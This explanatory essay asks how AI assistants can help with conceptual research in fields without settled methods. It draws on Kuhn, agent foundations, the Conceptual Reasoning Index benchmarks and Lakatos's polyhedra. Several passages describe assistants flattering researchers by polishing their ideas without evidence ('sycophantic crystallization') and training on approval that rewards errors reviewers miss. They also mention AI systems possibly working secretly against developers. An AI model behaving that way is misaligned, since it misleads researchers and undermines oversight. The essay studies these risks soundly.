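# How AI research assistants should support conceptual work in fields without settled methods

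## What is conceptual work, and why is it hard to assist?

Conceptual work is research that finds, sharpens or replaces the concepts in which people state a problem. People had to do conceptual work to establish what "charge" meant before anyone could measure it, but measuring the charge of the electron to one more decimal place is not conceptual work. The work relies mainly on argument, because researchers can test little until someone has settled what the test is about. Every discipline sometimes needs it, but in some young fields it takes up most of researchers' time. Researchers in those fields now use language models, the AI systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to question an idea, propose a definition or write out an argument in full. This help is hard to judge for much the same reason that the work itself is.

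### Fields without a paradigm

People often call such a field "preparadigmatic", a word that goes back to the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) used "normal science" for research that builds on a past achievement a whole community accepts as its foundation. The achievement is a paradigm if, like Newton's *Opticks*, it is impressive enough to draw a lasting group away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave that group plenty to solve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, an accepted solution of this kind suggests new puzzles and ways to attack them, and gives researchers a standard for judging the answers.

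Before Newton, people who studied light had no such standard. One school held that bodies give off particles, another that the medium between body and eye changes, and another that something streams out of the eye. Each stressed the phenomena its own theory explained best. Every author had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and wrote as much against the other schools as about nature. Kuhn insisted that they were scientists, but he called the net result of their work "something less than science".

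His history of electricity shows how missing concepts can affect which facts people record. A rubbed glass rod attracts chaff, which then bounces off again because of electrical repulsion. Anyone with a glass rod could have seen the bounce, but almost none of the early accounts of electricity mention it, because it looked like a mechanical effect.

Electrical research became a unified field through a school that thought of electricity as a fluid. That idea could barely explain the attractions and repulsions people already knew about, but it led several of its supporters to try bottling the fluid, which produced the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar did more than any other argument to persuade researchers of his theory, even though the theory never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. A well-informed adviser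 in 1740 could have given the fluid school excellent reasons to drop its idea, but that advice would have harmed electrical research.

### What researchers do all day

Agent foundations is the attempt to define mathematically what an agent is. An agent is, roughly, something that pursues goals using a model of the world. People in the field hope that an exact account will let them answer questions about powerful AI systems before anyone builds them. The field is small. *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) describes plans for a five-day conference of about 35 people.

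Alex Altair, an independent researcher in the field, describes his work in *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023). One of his goals is to define optimization, which he describes informally as steering a system's state into a smaller region of the states it could occupy. He keeps a list of cases that any definition has to classify, including a ball rolling down a hill, a bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle, an ideal gas at thermal equilibrium, biological evolution, humans and the entire universe.

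The list tests what happens when the informal description is taken literally. The ball optimizes, because it ends at the bottom wherever on the slope it starts. That may be acceptable, or the definition may have missed whatever separates a ball from a system that plans. The bottle cap confines the water to a small region, but it is odd to say that it steers anything. The gas is a harder case, because whether it optimizes depends on the level of description, which the definition does not mention. An isolated gas described by its temperature and pressure settles into the same state from many starting points. But if it is described molecule by molecule, its set of possible states does not shrink, because the laws of motion never merge two states into one. The researcher can narrow the definition, add a clause about descriptions, decide that the gas was never a case that mattered, or drop the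 framing (the choice of concepts, comparisons and questions through which one sees the problem) and start somewhere else.

Altair spends his days trying to clear up his own confusion, explaining ideas to other people to expose the gaps, writing formal definitions, going back to the examples and proving theorems. His generalizations sometimes drift away from the example that prompted them, and then he has to analyse the example again. He expects even incremental results to take years. In a later essay, *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) adds that he spends his time reading mathematics books, pacing around and thinking, and has never felt that he needed to run an experiment next.

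The thermometer came out of the same kind of work. NYU's lecture notes *Inventing Temperature* quote the astronomer Edmond Halley, who complained in 1693 that thermometer makers went by "Standards kept by each particular Workman". The notes follow the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of the same name, which Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* also summarises. To measure temperature, people needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature, and the boiling of water was an obvious candidate. Yet when the Royal Society appointed a committee to look into this in 1776, the boiling point differed by several degrees Fahrenheit between the best thermometers. Air pressure explained part of the difference. Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, suspected that air dissolved in the water also played a part, and spent four weeks shaking a flask of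 water to remove it. The airless water reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively. The steam above boiling water turned out to be a steadier standard than the water itself.

Fixed points did not settle the scale between them, because a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer that agree at freezing and at boiling can disagree halfway. To find out which fluid expands evenly with temperature, researchers needed a thermometer they already trusted. De Luc tried to get around this problem by mixing freezing and boiling water in known proportions and calculating the temperature the mixture should have. On a scale from 0 to 80, mercury read 38.6 where the calculation gave 40, according to NYU's notes. But the calculation assumes that equal amounts of heat warm water by equal steps, and nobody could check that without a trusted thermometer either.

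Henri Victor Regnault, a nineteenth-century French experimentalist, made progress when he stopped looking for the true temperature scale and asked a more modest question, whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other. This gave people a reason to keep using air thermometers, though it did not prove that they show the real temperature. Chang calls this pattern epistemic iteration, as Granados Mateo explains. Researchers start from a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then correct the original.

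De Luc and Regnault had an advantage over Altair because they could see when two thermometers in the same bath gave different readings. A researcher in agent foundations gets that kind of correction much less often, and has to rely on examples, proofs and other people's objections.

### The quarrel over the label

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend. Its researchers often call the whole field preparadigmatic, though some dislike the word. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to explain how a neural network computes its outputs by examining its internal parts. Lee Sharkey, who works in this branch, argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) that it has had a paradigm all along, since it took nearly all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience. He does not see this as good news, because neuroscience has not got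 very far with that paradigm. He also grants that his conclusion would change if interpretability were counted as a branch of machine learning instead.

A year earlier, Tan (2024), in *mech interp lacks good paradigms*, put the complaint more mildly, saying that researchers may not have the abstractions to understand what they are seeing. The post includes a joke about someone who has never heard of entropy, is puzzled by a quantity that rises both when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix, and concludes that it must stand for several unrelated things.

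Kuhn himself moved in this direction in a 1969 postscript, where he wrote that the schools of the "pre-paradigm" period have paradigms too. When a field matures, he wrote, it acquires a different kind of paradigm, one that identifies solvable puzzles and provides clues to their solutions. On this reading, Sharkey and Tan hardly disagree.

Another complaint is that people draw the wrong advice from Kuhn. Some alignment researchers take the label as a reason to spend a lot of effort explaining their own framing, hoping that the field will gradually converge. Kuhn's history gives this little support. The electricians did not persuade one another; most of the next generation followed Franklin after he explained an apparatus that his rivals also found baffling.

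A reader's long reply to Altair's 2025 essay comes close to making the harshest charge, that the word "conceptual" excuses weak work. The critic points out that Altair could test his ideas on humans and present-day AI models, and asks why anyone should trust a theory of agency about future systems if it implies nothing about either. The critic adds that most elegant mathematics never applies to anything, and that people remember the exceptions because they make good stories. Another reader responds by citing Einstein's thought experiments and Turing's machines, and notes that most experiments come to nothing too. The critic replies that physicists' ideas of this kind succeeded because somebody later checked them against the world.

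The critic seems right that a check is eventually needed, but an experiment may not be the best next step for someone who cannot yet say what it would measure. De Luc and Regnault were in that position for much of the time. "Preparadigmatic" is a useful word if it means only that researchers in a field do not yet share concepts, methods or standards for what counts as a solution. Working in such a field doesn't excuse researchers from checking their work. If anything, it makes their job harder, because they have to argue for the standard as well as the result.

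### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

The missing standard also makes conceptual work hard to hand to a machine. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) uses the alignment researcher Jan Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria of success, so experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and competent judges may disagree, as they do about what a research paper's results imply. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. People can reliably recognize a picture of a bus, even though hardly anyone can specify exactly what makes it one.

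Conceptual work is difficult to assist when it involves hard-to-supervise tasks, where human judgement of the result is systematically flawed. For example, ten papers might each offer evidence that a new AI system is not secretly working against its developers, but all rest on the same doubtful theory of how such systems behave. A reader who treats them as ten independent findings will be far too confident. Asking more readers won't help if they all make the same mistake.

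Conceptual work mixes all of these. Once Altair has a definition of optimization, deriving a theorem from it is crisp. Whether the definition captures what he meant is fuzzy, and if everyone in the field shares a bad intuition about it, the question becomes hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues cite the luminiferous aether, the medium in which nineteenth-century physicists believed light waves travelled until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up. They say the idea lacked supporting evidence, which is a little unfair, since every other wave then known needed a medium. But the example is better for that, because it means careful people with decent reasons agreed on a wrong answer for decades.

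### How developers train a chat model

Developers first pretrain a chat model by running a very large amount of text through a neural network and adjusting it to predict each next word or piece of a word. This model can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions, so they tune it, usually first on sample conversations and then by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, human raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers use many of these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. They fit the scores so that the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If the scores are equal, each answer has an even chance of being preferred, and if A leads by 2, its chance is about 88%. The chat model then produces new answers, the reward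 model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model toward higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

This procedure uses raters' approval as a proxy for truth. That works fairly well in programming, because raters can run the code, and developers can also bypass raters and reward the model directly for passing tests. A definition can't be checked by running it, so a rater may approve of a fluent paragraph proposing one, and the counterexample may turn up months later. Experts also disagree fairly often. The AI company Anthropic built a benchmark of pairwise choices between AI safety proposals and looked for cases where people agree, but still put researchers' agreement with its labels at only 77%, where chance would give 50%. Those were proposals for empirical research, and agreement about purely conceptual proposals is unlikely to be higher. Bowkis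 and colleagues argue that training on approval actually favours the errors that reviewers miss. The problem is not new. Leike (2023) began *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk about extending RLHF to harder tasks, by warning the audience not to expect solutions.

Researchers who work with a model trained this way on conceptual problems run three risks. The model can restate a vague idea as axioms or equations before anyone knows what the idea has to capture, so that later work develops the formula and neglects the idea (premature formalization). It can agree with the idea and polish it until it looks like a theory, without any new evidence (sycophantic crystallization). And because many researchers consult the same few models, it can lead them to adopt the same framing while the field still needs rival schools of thought (homogenization).

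## How well do current models reason about conceptual questions?

How much these risks matter depends partly on how well the models reason. An assistant that can tell a promising definition from an empty one would catch many of its own mistakes. The most direct attempt to measure this reasoning is the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research built with Anthropic. It combines three benchmarks into a score from 0 to 100, where 0 is random guessing (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 73.6. Cooper and colleagues estimate that a model could get at most about 91.

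### Grading arguments when nobody has the answer

Most of the score comes from a benchmark called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), described in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). It marks arguments because nobody knows the correct answer to questions like "Is utilitarianism true?" Suppose someone proposes utilitarianism, roughly the view that people should do whatever produces the most total well-being. One critic might bring up the trolley problem, where people's reactions to killing one person to save five seem to depend on more than the consequences. Another might point out that the theory struggles with infinite amounts of well-being. Philosophers who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that both objections are sensible, that the trolley problem is the more central one, and that infinity hardly matters if the proposal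 covers only finite cases.

The dataset has 560 position texts on topics such as decision theory, philosophy and AI risk, with 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 expert ratings of those arguments. The experts score each argument from 0 to 1 on several dimensions. Centrality is how much weaker the position would be if the claim under attack were false, and strength is how far the argument refutes that claim. The experts also score correctness, clarity, irrelevant padding and whether the argument sticks to one issue. Their overall rating starts from strength times centrality, so an argument that completely refutes a claim with a centrality of 0.5 starts at 0.5. The model under test rates the same arguments. Its LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

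One position text is an attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is", which many philosophers think is impossible. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is mistaken, because the premise only reports Aunt Dahlia's belief and could be true even if nobody ought to do anything. Three experts gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall. A better critique is that the "ought" is in the second premise, since anyone who calls all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs true is endorsing her moral beliefs too. The same experts gave that one 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave the bad critique 0.9, accepting the objection even after noting that the premise only describes a belief. Cooper and colleagues call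 this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong verdict without thinking very much.

All this assumes that experts agree more about arguments than about conclusions. To test this, four to six people independently rated about 50 arguments, then discussed them for seven or eight hours. They resolved most of their large disagreements, leaving three. They also largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views about its conclusion.

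One of these concerned a text arguing that poverty doesn't reduce anyone's freedom, because only interference by other people can. According to the critique, if one person is born without legs and the government removes another's legs at birth, it is odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Three raters gave this 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, and Emery Cooper gave it 0.35. The argument's strength depends on whether the reader shares the intuition, as it does with Altair's bottle cap.

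### Consistency and decision theory

ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) uses a different way to test models without an answer key. It asks a model for several probabilities or preferences and checks whether they are consistent. Suppose A is "some AI systems will be conscious by 2050" and B is "most countries will give AI systems legal rights by 2050". One copy of the model gives A a probability of 30%, and another gives A and B together a probability of 40%. These answers are inconsistent because A happens whenever A and B both happen, so P(A) must be at least as large as P(A and B). The answers imply that A without B has a probability of −10%. Answers of 30% and 12% would pass the check.

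Models generated close to 14,000 constraints of 18 types, and the index uses the 567 that the researchers checked and approved. Failing many of them is good evidence that a model's reasoning about the topic is unreliable. Passing is weaker evidence of reliable reasoning, because a model can hold a false theory with perfect consistency, and a model that answers 50% to both of the questions above also passes.

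The third benchmark, DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark), covers situations where an agent's choice is evidence about the behavior of someone else, such as a copy of the agent or a predictor. In Newcomb's problem, the best-known case, you can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Philosophers still disagree about what to do, but the 407 questions that count toward the index have correct answers. Caspar Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote most of them, and Cooper checked them all. The index excludes another 130 questions about models' attitudes, such as whether they recommend taking only the closed box.

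According to Epoch AI, random guessing scores 40% on DTBench, a decision theory benchmark. Claude Fable 5 scored 98%, which means about eight mistakes. Decision theory is about as abstract as philosophy gets, so abstract subject matter doesn't seem to be what holds models back. But a question is still a well-defined task if a second expert can confirm its answer.

### What goes into the 73.6

LMCA makes up 60% of the index, and ACCoRD and DTBench make up 20% each. Because expert ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues expect even an ideal judge of arguments to score about 85 on LMCA. The other two benchmarks have ceilings at or near 100, so the ceiling for the whole index is about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). The top model's score has a 95% confidence interval of ±2.1.

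The overall score slightly overstates how useful the models are to someone who wants help with fuzzy questions. If Opus 5 does about as well on DTBench as Fable 5, about 19 of its 73.6 points come from that benchmark, which leaves about 54 of the 71 points realistically available on the other two.

LMCA scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of flattening. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect the benchmark to begin saturating around mid-2027. Their announcement gives scores as of 10 August 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were released in September, so if the trend has held, the best models now score somewhat higher. General ability doesn't completely determine the ranking. Fable 5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' top models on many other benchmarks but not on this one.

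### What the index leaves out

Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments. The dataset has only 2,140 ratings, so at least 782 arguments, more than half, have a single rater, who is nearly always Cooper. Her rating of the critique about legs was an outlier, but three colleagues also rated it, and their scores raised the average. Most arguments have no second rating to offset hers. Cooper and colleagues say that a different choice of raters might have changed their results. They also warn that a model could do fairly well just by recognizing style, because the model-written critiques tend to be weak and the long ones the researchers wrote are almost always strong.

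The index also tests only whether a model can judge arguments. Cooper and colleagues have a method for testing whether a model can produce them, which they hope to add to the index later. One model writes a new argument against a position text, and another rates it after seeing the rubric and the experts' ratings of existing arguments against the same text. But this would still measure only objections to a finished text. Someone in Altair's position may need a candidate definition, a missing example or a reason to drop the question, and none of the three benchmarks tests whether a model can supply these.

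None of them covers a long conversation either. On LMCA, the model reads a text and an objection to it, both written by strangers, and gives a single rating. A researcher may spend an afternoon with an assistant whose later answers build on its earlier ones, including any mistaken ones. The assistant can also usually infer which answer the researcher wants.

### Physics problems that arrive already stated

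Models do much better when someone else has already done the conceptual work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists, each with an answer that is easy to check and hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and tools for running code, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, and two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3, solved 27 and 21 respectively. Without web search, Astra and Opus 5.5 each solved 46.

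One problem concerns a black hole's Page time, roughly when the entropy of its radiation stops growing. The problem is set in four dimensions, and a published paper works out a similar case in five. The solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations and solve them numerically, taking care near the points where they diverge. One of the paper's authors took about a day to do this. Gemini and GLM found the right formulas but used the five-dimensional versions unchanged.

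Astra missed only one problem, the least well posed. The task was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and the intended solution plays on the wording of the question. The physicists kept it because researchers sometimes start from slightly imprecise data and have to bend a rule to make sense of it. One problem isn't enough to conclude that models fail as soon as a question becomes vague, and someone who builds a puzzle backwards from its solution has an unfair advantage over the solver.

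Chandra and colleagues don't think their result makes Astra a physicist. They describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, which uses known techniques to extend a known result. A calculation with a checkable answer comes late in the work, after someone has built a theory, asked a good question about it and made that question calculable. In their experience, current agents are poor at these earlier steps. When a problem proves too hard, a good physicist finds a simpler one that is just as interesting, which agents rarely do well. When asked for new problems, agents tend to dwell on details that a human would find dull. Chandra and colleagues say these are impressions that they can't quantify and that other researchers may not share.

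Tests that grade the reasoning as well as the final number also give lower scores. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changed the theoretical conditions behind published results and asked models what would follow, with rubrics for the separate parts of each problem. Without tools, five models solved between 8 and 32 of the 43 problems. Tools helped four of the five, but conceptual errors and missing arguments persisted. The scores may be lower simply because these models were weaker than Astra. But Chandra and colleagues graded only final answers, so they would have missed a gap in an argument that still led to the right number.

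### Reports from agent foundations

Few researchers in agent foundations have publicly described how they use the models. The most useful account is *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a 2026 thread on LessWrong, a forum where many of them discuss their work. One researcher who works with David Lorell writes there that Lorell tries to hand something to a language model about once a day. According to this researcher, the models work best as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding a known fact that bears on the problem, and they sometimes combine a few such facts into a proof that is technically dense but conceptually simple. The researcher finds them "almost always useless" for anything novel, where they produce words that sound relevant but don't add up to a meaning.

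This evidence comes from roughly one working partnership and mostly concerns models that are now out of date. Another participant asked about two newer models, Fable and Sol, having noticed no significant difference but also having become lazy about testing. Someone replied that it was too early to tell and that stress tests were under way, but that both models were definitely better at what earlier models already did fairly well. The thread also describes a dramatic speed-up in coding within a few months, so the verdict on theory may no longer hold.

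A later report is more favourable. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, a November roundup of reactions to Anthropic's newest model, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the model with solving two open problems in theoretical physics and with original academic research that was interesting and useful. Neither example comes from agent foundations. The same month, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried the two leading models and four others on more ordinary work, using real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

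"Anything novel" is probably the wrong place to draw the line. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, and nobody could have looked those proofs up. But those tasks were clearly defined, and the agent foundations researchers may have wanted something else, a concept that clarifies a confused question. Commenters in the thread and the physicists both complain about the models' "taste", which may point to the same weakness, although the commenters mean taste in code. For now, researchers have better grounds for asking a model to find a known result, finish a proof or attack a written argument than for asking which new concept is worth pursuing.

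### Ability, elicitation or the judges

A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks the ability. It may have an ability that the prompt or its training fails to bring out, which researchers call a problem of elicitation. There is decent evidence for this in judging arguments. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, researchers took Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model, and trained it briefly on a few hundred of the LMCA ratings. On arguments it hadn't seen, this closed about half the gap between Qwen and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Longer training on one portion of the data cut Qwen's error by about half, from 0.111 to 0.053. (The error is the share of pairs of arguments that the model puts in the wrong order, with more weight on pairs that the expert rated far apart.)

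The few hundred ratings probably got Qwen to use an ability it already had to tell many good arguments from bad ones, since so few ratings are unlikely to have taught it to do philosophy. It may also have learned what these raters like. The gains remained when the researchers reworded the critiques, so Qwen hadn't just memorized phrases, though it could still have relied on cues that rewording doesn't remove.

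Most of the improvement was in how Qwen scored weak arguments written by other models. Before training, Qwen gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or below, compared with 10% of the human-written critiques rated that low. After training, it gave none of them such a high score. Fluent, confident prose may have raised Qwen's original scores even when the reasoning was poor. The gap may also reflect how the critiques were chosen, because Cooper and colleagues picked some of the model-written ones for having misled or divided earlier AI judges. Either way, when a researcher drafts an argument with one model, another model's approval is a weak check on it.

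The format of a test can also make models seem less capable than they are. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) asked twelve frontier models to apply a moral principle to a situation and set out the steps from premises to verdict. In follow-up experiments, they traced much of the low scoring to the output format and their framing of the task.

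Extra thinking time did little for the models of 2025. On LMCA, it cut Claude Opus 4.1's ranking error from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, with both differences well within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this kind of thinking mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. If so, at least part of the gap came from a lack of ability, or at least couldn't be fixed with a longer prompt. Newer models may benefit more. In the Qwen researchers' small comparison, Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.065 when it answered directly and 0.050 when it reasoned first.

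Errors by the judges are harder to rule out. The ceiling of 91 accounts for disagreement among experts, so ordinary noise can't explain why Opus 5 falls 17 points short of it. But the ceiling doesn't account for mistakes that all the experts share. In the physics study, Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. They went back to the physicists who had supplied the problems and could settle each case by redoing the calculation. Every time, the physicists' solution had a subtle error and Astra was right.

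Cooper did something similar. She reviewed her ratings alongside the best models' judgements and felt that rereading the arguments helped much more than seeing those judgements. Perhaps she had little to learn from the models of 2025. But if a model's output had included a correct point that she and her colleagues had all missed, they could not have confirmed it by redoing a calculation, and the model would have received a lower score for a correct judgement.

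## When should an assistant turn a vague idea into a formal one?

Formalization restates an informal idea as definitions, axioms, equations or code. It is appealing because it can turn a conceptual question into a calculation that anyone can redo. With a language model, a researcher can type a few sentences and quickly get back a page of definitions and theorems. Sometimes the idea needs this, but the speed also makes it easy to formalize too soon.

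### How the formula takes over

Suppose Altair gave an assistant only his one-sentence description of optimization, about steering a system into a smaller region of states, and asked for a definition. The assistant could sensibly answer that a system optimizes if there is a set B of starting states and a smaller set T of target states, such that after some fixed time every state in B has moved into T. For simplicity, assume the number of states is finite, so that "smaller" means "has fewer members".

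The assistant has now picked one of several readings. "Steering" might have meant that the system still reaches T when something knocks it off course, or that some part of the system represents T as a goal. The definition includes neither. It also treats "state" as if a system had only one description, although Altair's isolated gas is a hard case because it has two. The definition leaves out the parts of the idea that were hardest to write down. The assistant may have used the nearest familiar definition, a habit that researcher Jan Kulveit calls conceptual rounding.

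One theorem that follows from the definition is that a system cannot optimize if its laws of motion never merge two states into one. If B has k states, they remain k different states later on, so they can't all fit into a set with fewer than k members. Physicists usually take the laws of an isolated system to be of this kind, so it seems to follow that the universe as a whole never optimizes. That conclusion comes from simple counting applied to a definition that ignores levels of description, and is not the discovery about the universe that it appears to be.

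The entire universe is on Altair's list of cases, so he could either treat the theorem as a sign that the definition is wrong or decide that the universe never belonged on the list. After a month of proving further theorems, he would probably find the second option more appealing than he should. He might then publish a paper in which "optimization" means only that B and T exist, and a proof checker would find no mistake in it.

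This example is invented, and Altair would probably catch the problem, since he habitually goes back to his examples. But someone writing the definition by hand, without an assistant to speed it up, would have spent longer on the word "steering" and might have noticed that it was causing trouble.

Even a vague idea can have boundaries that a formula gets wrong, because people often know which cases belong to a concept before they can say why. Altair's list contains information that his one-sentence description lacks, and a definition built from the sentence alone loses that information.

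### Carnap's criteria, and what "premature" means

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap spent much of his career replacing vague concepts with exact ones. He called this explication, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his description of it as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* sets out the four qualities he looked for in the replacement:

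- Similarity: the new concept keeps many of the old one's intended uses.
- Exactness: it belongs, where possible, to a clear and precise language, often a mathematical one.
- Fruitfulness: it helps people state general laws, or connects the subject to theories that already work.
- Simplicity: it is the simplest concept that does the rest.

A new concept's usefulness can conflict with its similarity to the old one. People once counted whales as fish, but biologists adopted a concept of fish that excluded them because it was more useful. Carnap allowed considerable differences between the old concept and the new one, and he didn't think there was a single correct replacement.

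A researcher can't judge all four of Carnap's criteria at the same time. Exactness and simplicity can be judged as soon as someone writes the formula down, but to judge similarity, the researcher needs to know which uses of the old concept matter. Carnap therefore put an informal step first, in which people use examples and explanations to specify the context and purpose they have in mind. The logician Alfred Tarski, for instance, defined truth for sentences, not the sense of "true" in "true friend". Fruitfulness takes longest to judge, because somebody has to use the new concept first.

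A formalization is premature if people adopt it for its exactness and simplicity before they can judge its similarity or fruitfulness. Trying a formula for an afternoon without adopting it is harmless and usually a good idea. In the story, the definition with B and T was premature because the assistant never saw the list of cases and Altair stopped consulting it. If he had checked the definition against the list on the first day, he could have rejected it and learned that levels of description matter.

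Language models make this mistake easier because they can produce exact statements with little effort. A page of symbols used to take effort to write, so it was weak evidence that somebody had thought hard about a concept, but it is hardly evidence of that now.

Carnap thought that people should not make a concept more precise until they need to. People managed with "warm" for a very long time before anyone needed "25 degrees", and the history of the thermometer shows how much work it can take to make a concept precise.

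The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that explication changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many of these problems come from loose wording, so it is no loss if they disappear. Each description fits some cases. In a young field, often nobody can tell yet whether what a formula leaves out is the confusion or the subject itself, so an assistant that formalizes an idea should at least report what it left out.

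### Euler's polyhedra

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of mathematics, thought that good definitions come late. His *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963) retells a long stretch of the history of geometry as an argument in an imaginary classroom. The class has noticed that for a solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces always seems to be 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

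The teacher offers a proof that goes back to the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy. You imagine that the solid is hollow, with a rubber surface, then cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. Next you draw diagonals until every piece is a triangle, which doesn't change V − E + F because each diagonal adds one edge and one face. Then you remove the triangles one at a time, in an order that leaves the total unchanged, until only one remains. It has three corners, three edges and one face, so the total is 1, and putting back the face you cut out makes it 2.

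A pupil then produces a cube with a cubic hollow inside it. It has twice as many vertices, edges and faces as a cube, so the total is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. (The mathematician Simon Lhuilier got the idea from a friend's mineral collection, in which some crystals had other crystals inside them.) Another pupil, Delta, replies that this isn't a polyhedron, because a polyhedron is a surface and the hollow cube has two.

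The class finds a single surface that breaks the rule, two tetrahedra joined along an edge, which give 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. Delta adds a clause to his definition requiring exactly two faces to meet at each edge. Then someone offers a picture frame, which gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, and he adds another clause. Lakatos calls this way of excluding counterexamples monster-barring. One exasperated pupil suggests defining a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2, which would end the argument. According to Lakatos, a nineteenth-century mathematician had seriously suggested much the same thing.

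Whether the picture frame breaks the rule depends on what counts as a face. The count for the frame assumes mitred corners, where diagonal joints divide the front and back into four flat pieces each. If the front and back are each a single ring-shaped face, the frame has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 10 faces, and 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. Someone could define "polyhedron" very carefully and still miss this.

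If an assistant had joined the class on the first day and fixed the meaning of "polyhedron" as a solid without dents, holes or hollows, its definition would have been a good summary of the solids people mostly had in mind. The theorem would have been true, and today a computer could check the proof. But the hollow cube and the picture frame would never have come up, because the definition excluded them.

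The class would have missed that V − E + F measures something about surfaces. For a single closed surface whose faces have no holes in them, it is 2 if the surface can be deformed into a sphere and 0 if it can be deformed into the surface of a ring. The hollow cube gives 4 because it has two sphere-like surfaces worth 2 each. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) points out that the polyhedra the formula had picked out, those equivalent to a sphere, were worth distinguishing after all. Mathematicians discovered this by taking the exceptions seriously, and it became part of topology, the study of properties that survive stretching.

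Lakatos is scathing about certainty that rests on a narrow concept. A pupil in his dialogue calls it a symptom of "lack of imagination, of conceptual poverty", and Lakatos adds in a footnote that this was Cauchy's situation. Cauchy knew about star-shaped solids, including one for which vertices minus edges plus faces is 12 − 30 + 12 = −6. He published ideas about these solids but left them out when he discussed his general theorem.

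An argument late in the dialogue makes early definitions look better. In 1794 Adrien-Marie Legendre had defined a polyhedron as any solid bounded by plane faces. He meant the ordinary ones, but his definition also covers hollow cubes and picture frames. A pupil called Pi argues that this allowed critics to take Legendre's words literally and find objects he had never thought of. On this account the early definition helped because it was accidentally too wide, and people looked for strange things that satisfied it. Delta's later clauses were less useful. The one that excluded the picture frame may also have excluded some ordinary solids with dents.

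An assistant that wrote down Legendre's definition on the first day might have helped the class, provided it then looked for odd solids and kept them. The harm comes from defining the concept so that it excludes the exceptions.

The proof also changed the concept. Cauchy's argument also works on a globe with countries drawn on it, as long as no country or sea is ring-shaped, but nobody in 1750 would have called a globe a polyhedron. In Carnap's terms, mathematicians gave up a lot of similarity to the old concept and gained a lot of fruitfulness, but they could see this trade-off only after they had the proof. Lakatos used this against Carnap, complaining about people who want to clarify concepts before scientific discussion starts. That is a little unfair to Carnap, who expected people to keep revising their explications, but it is a good criticism of an assistant that defines a concept at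 the start and never revisits the definition.

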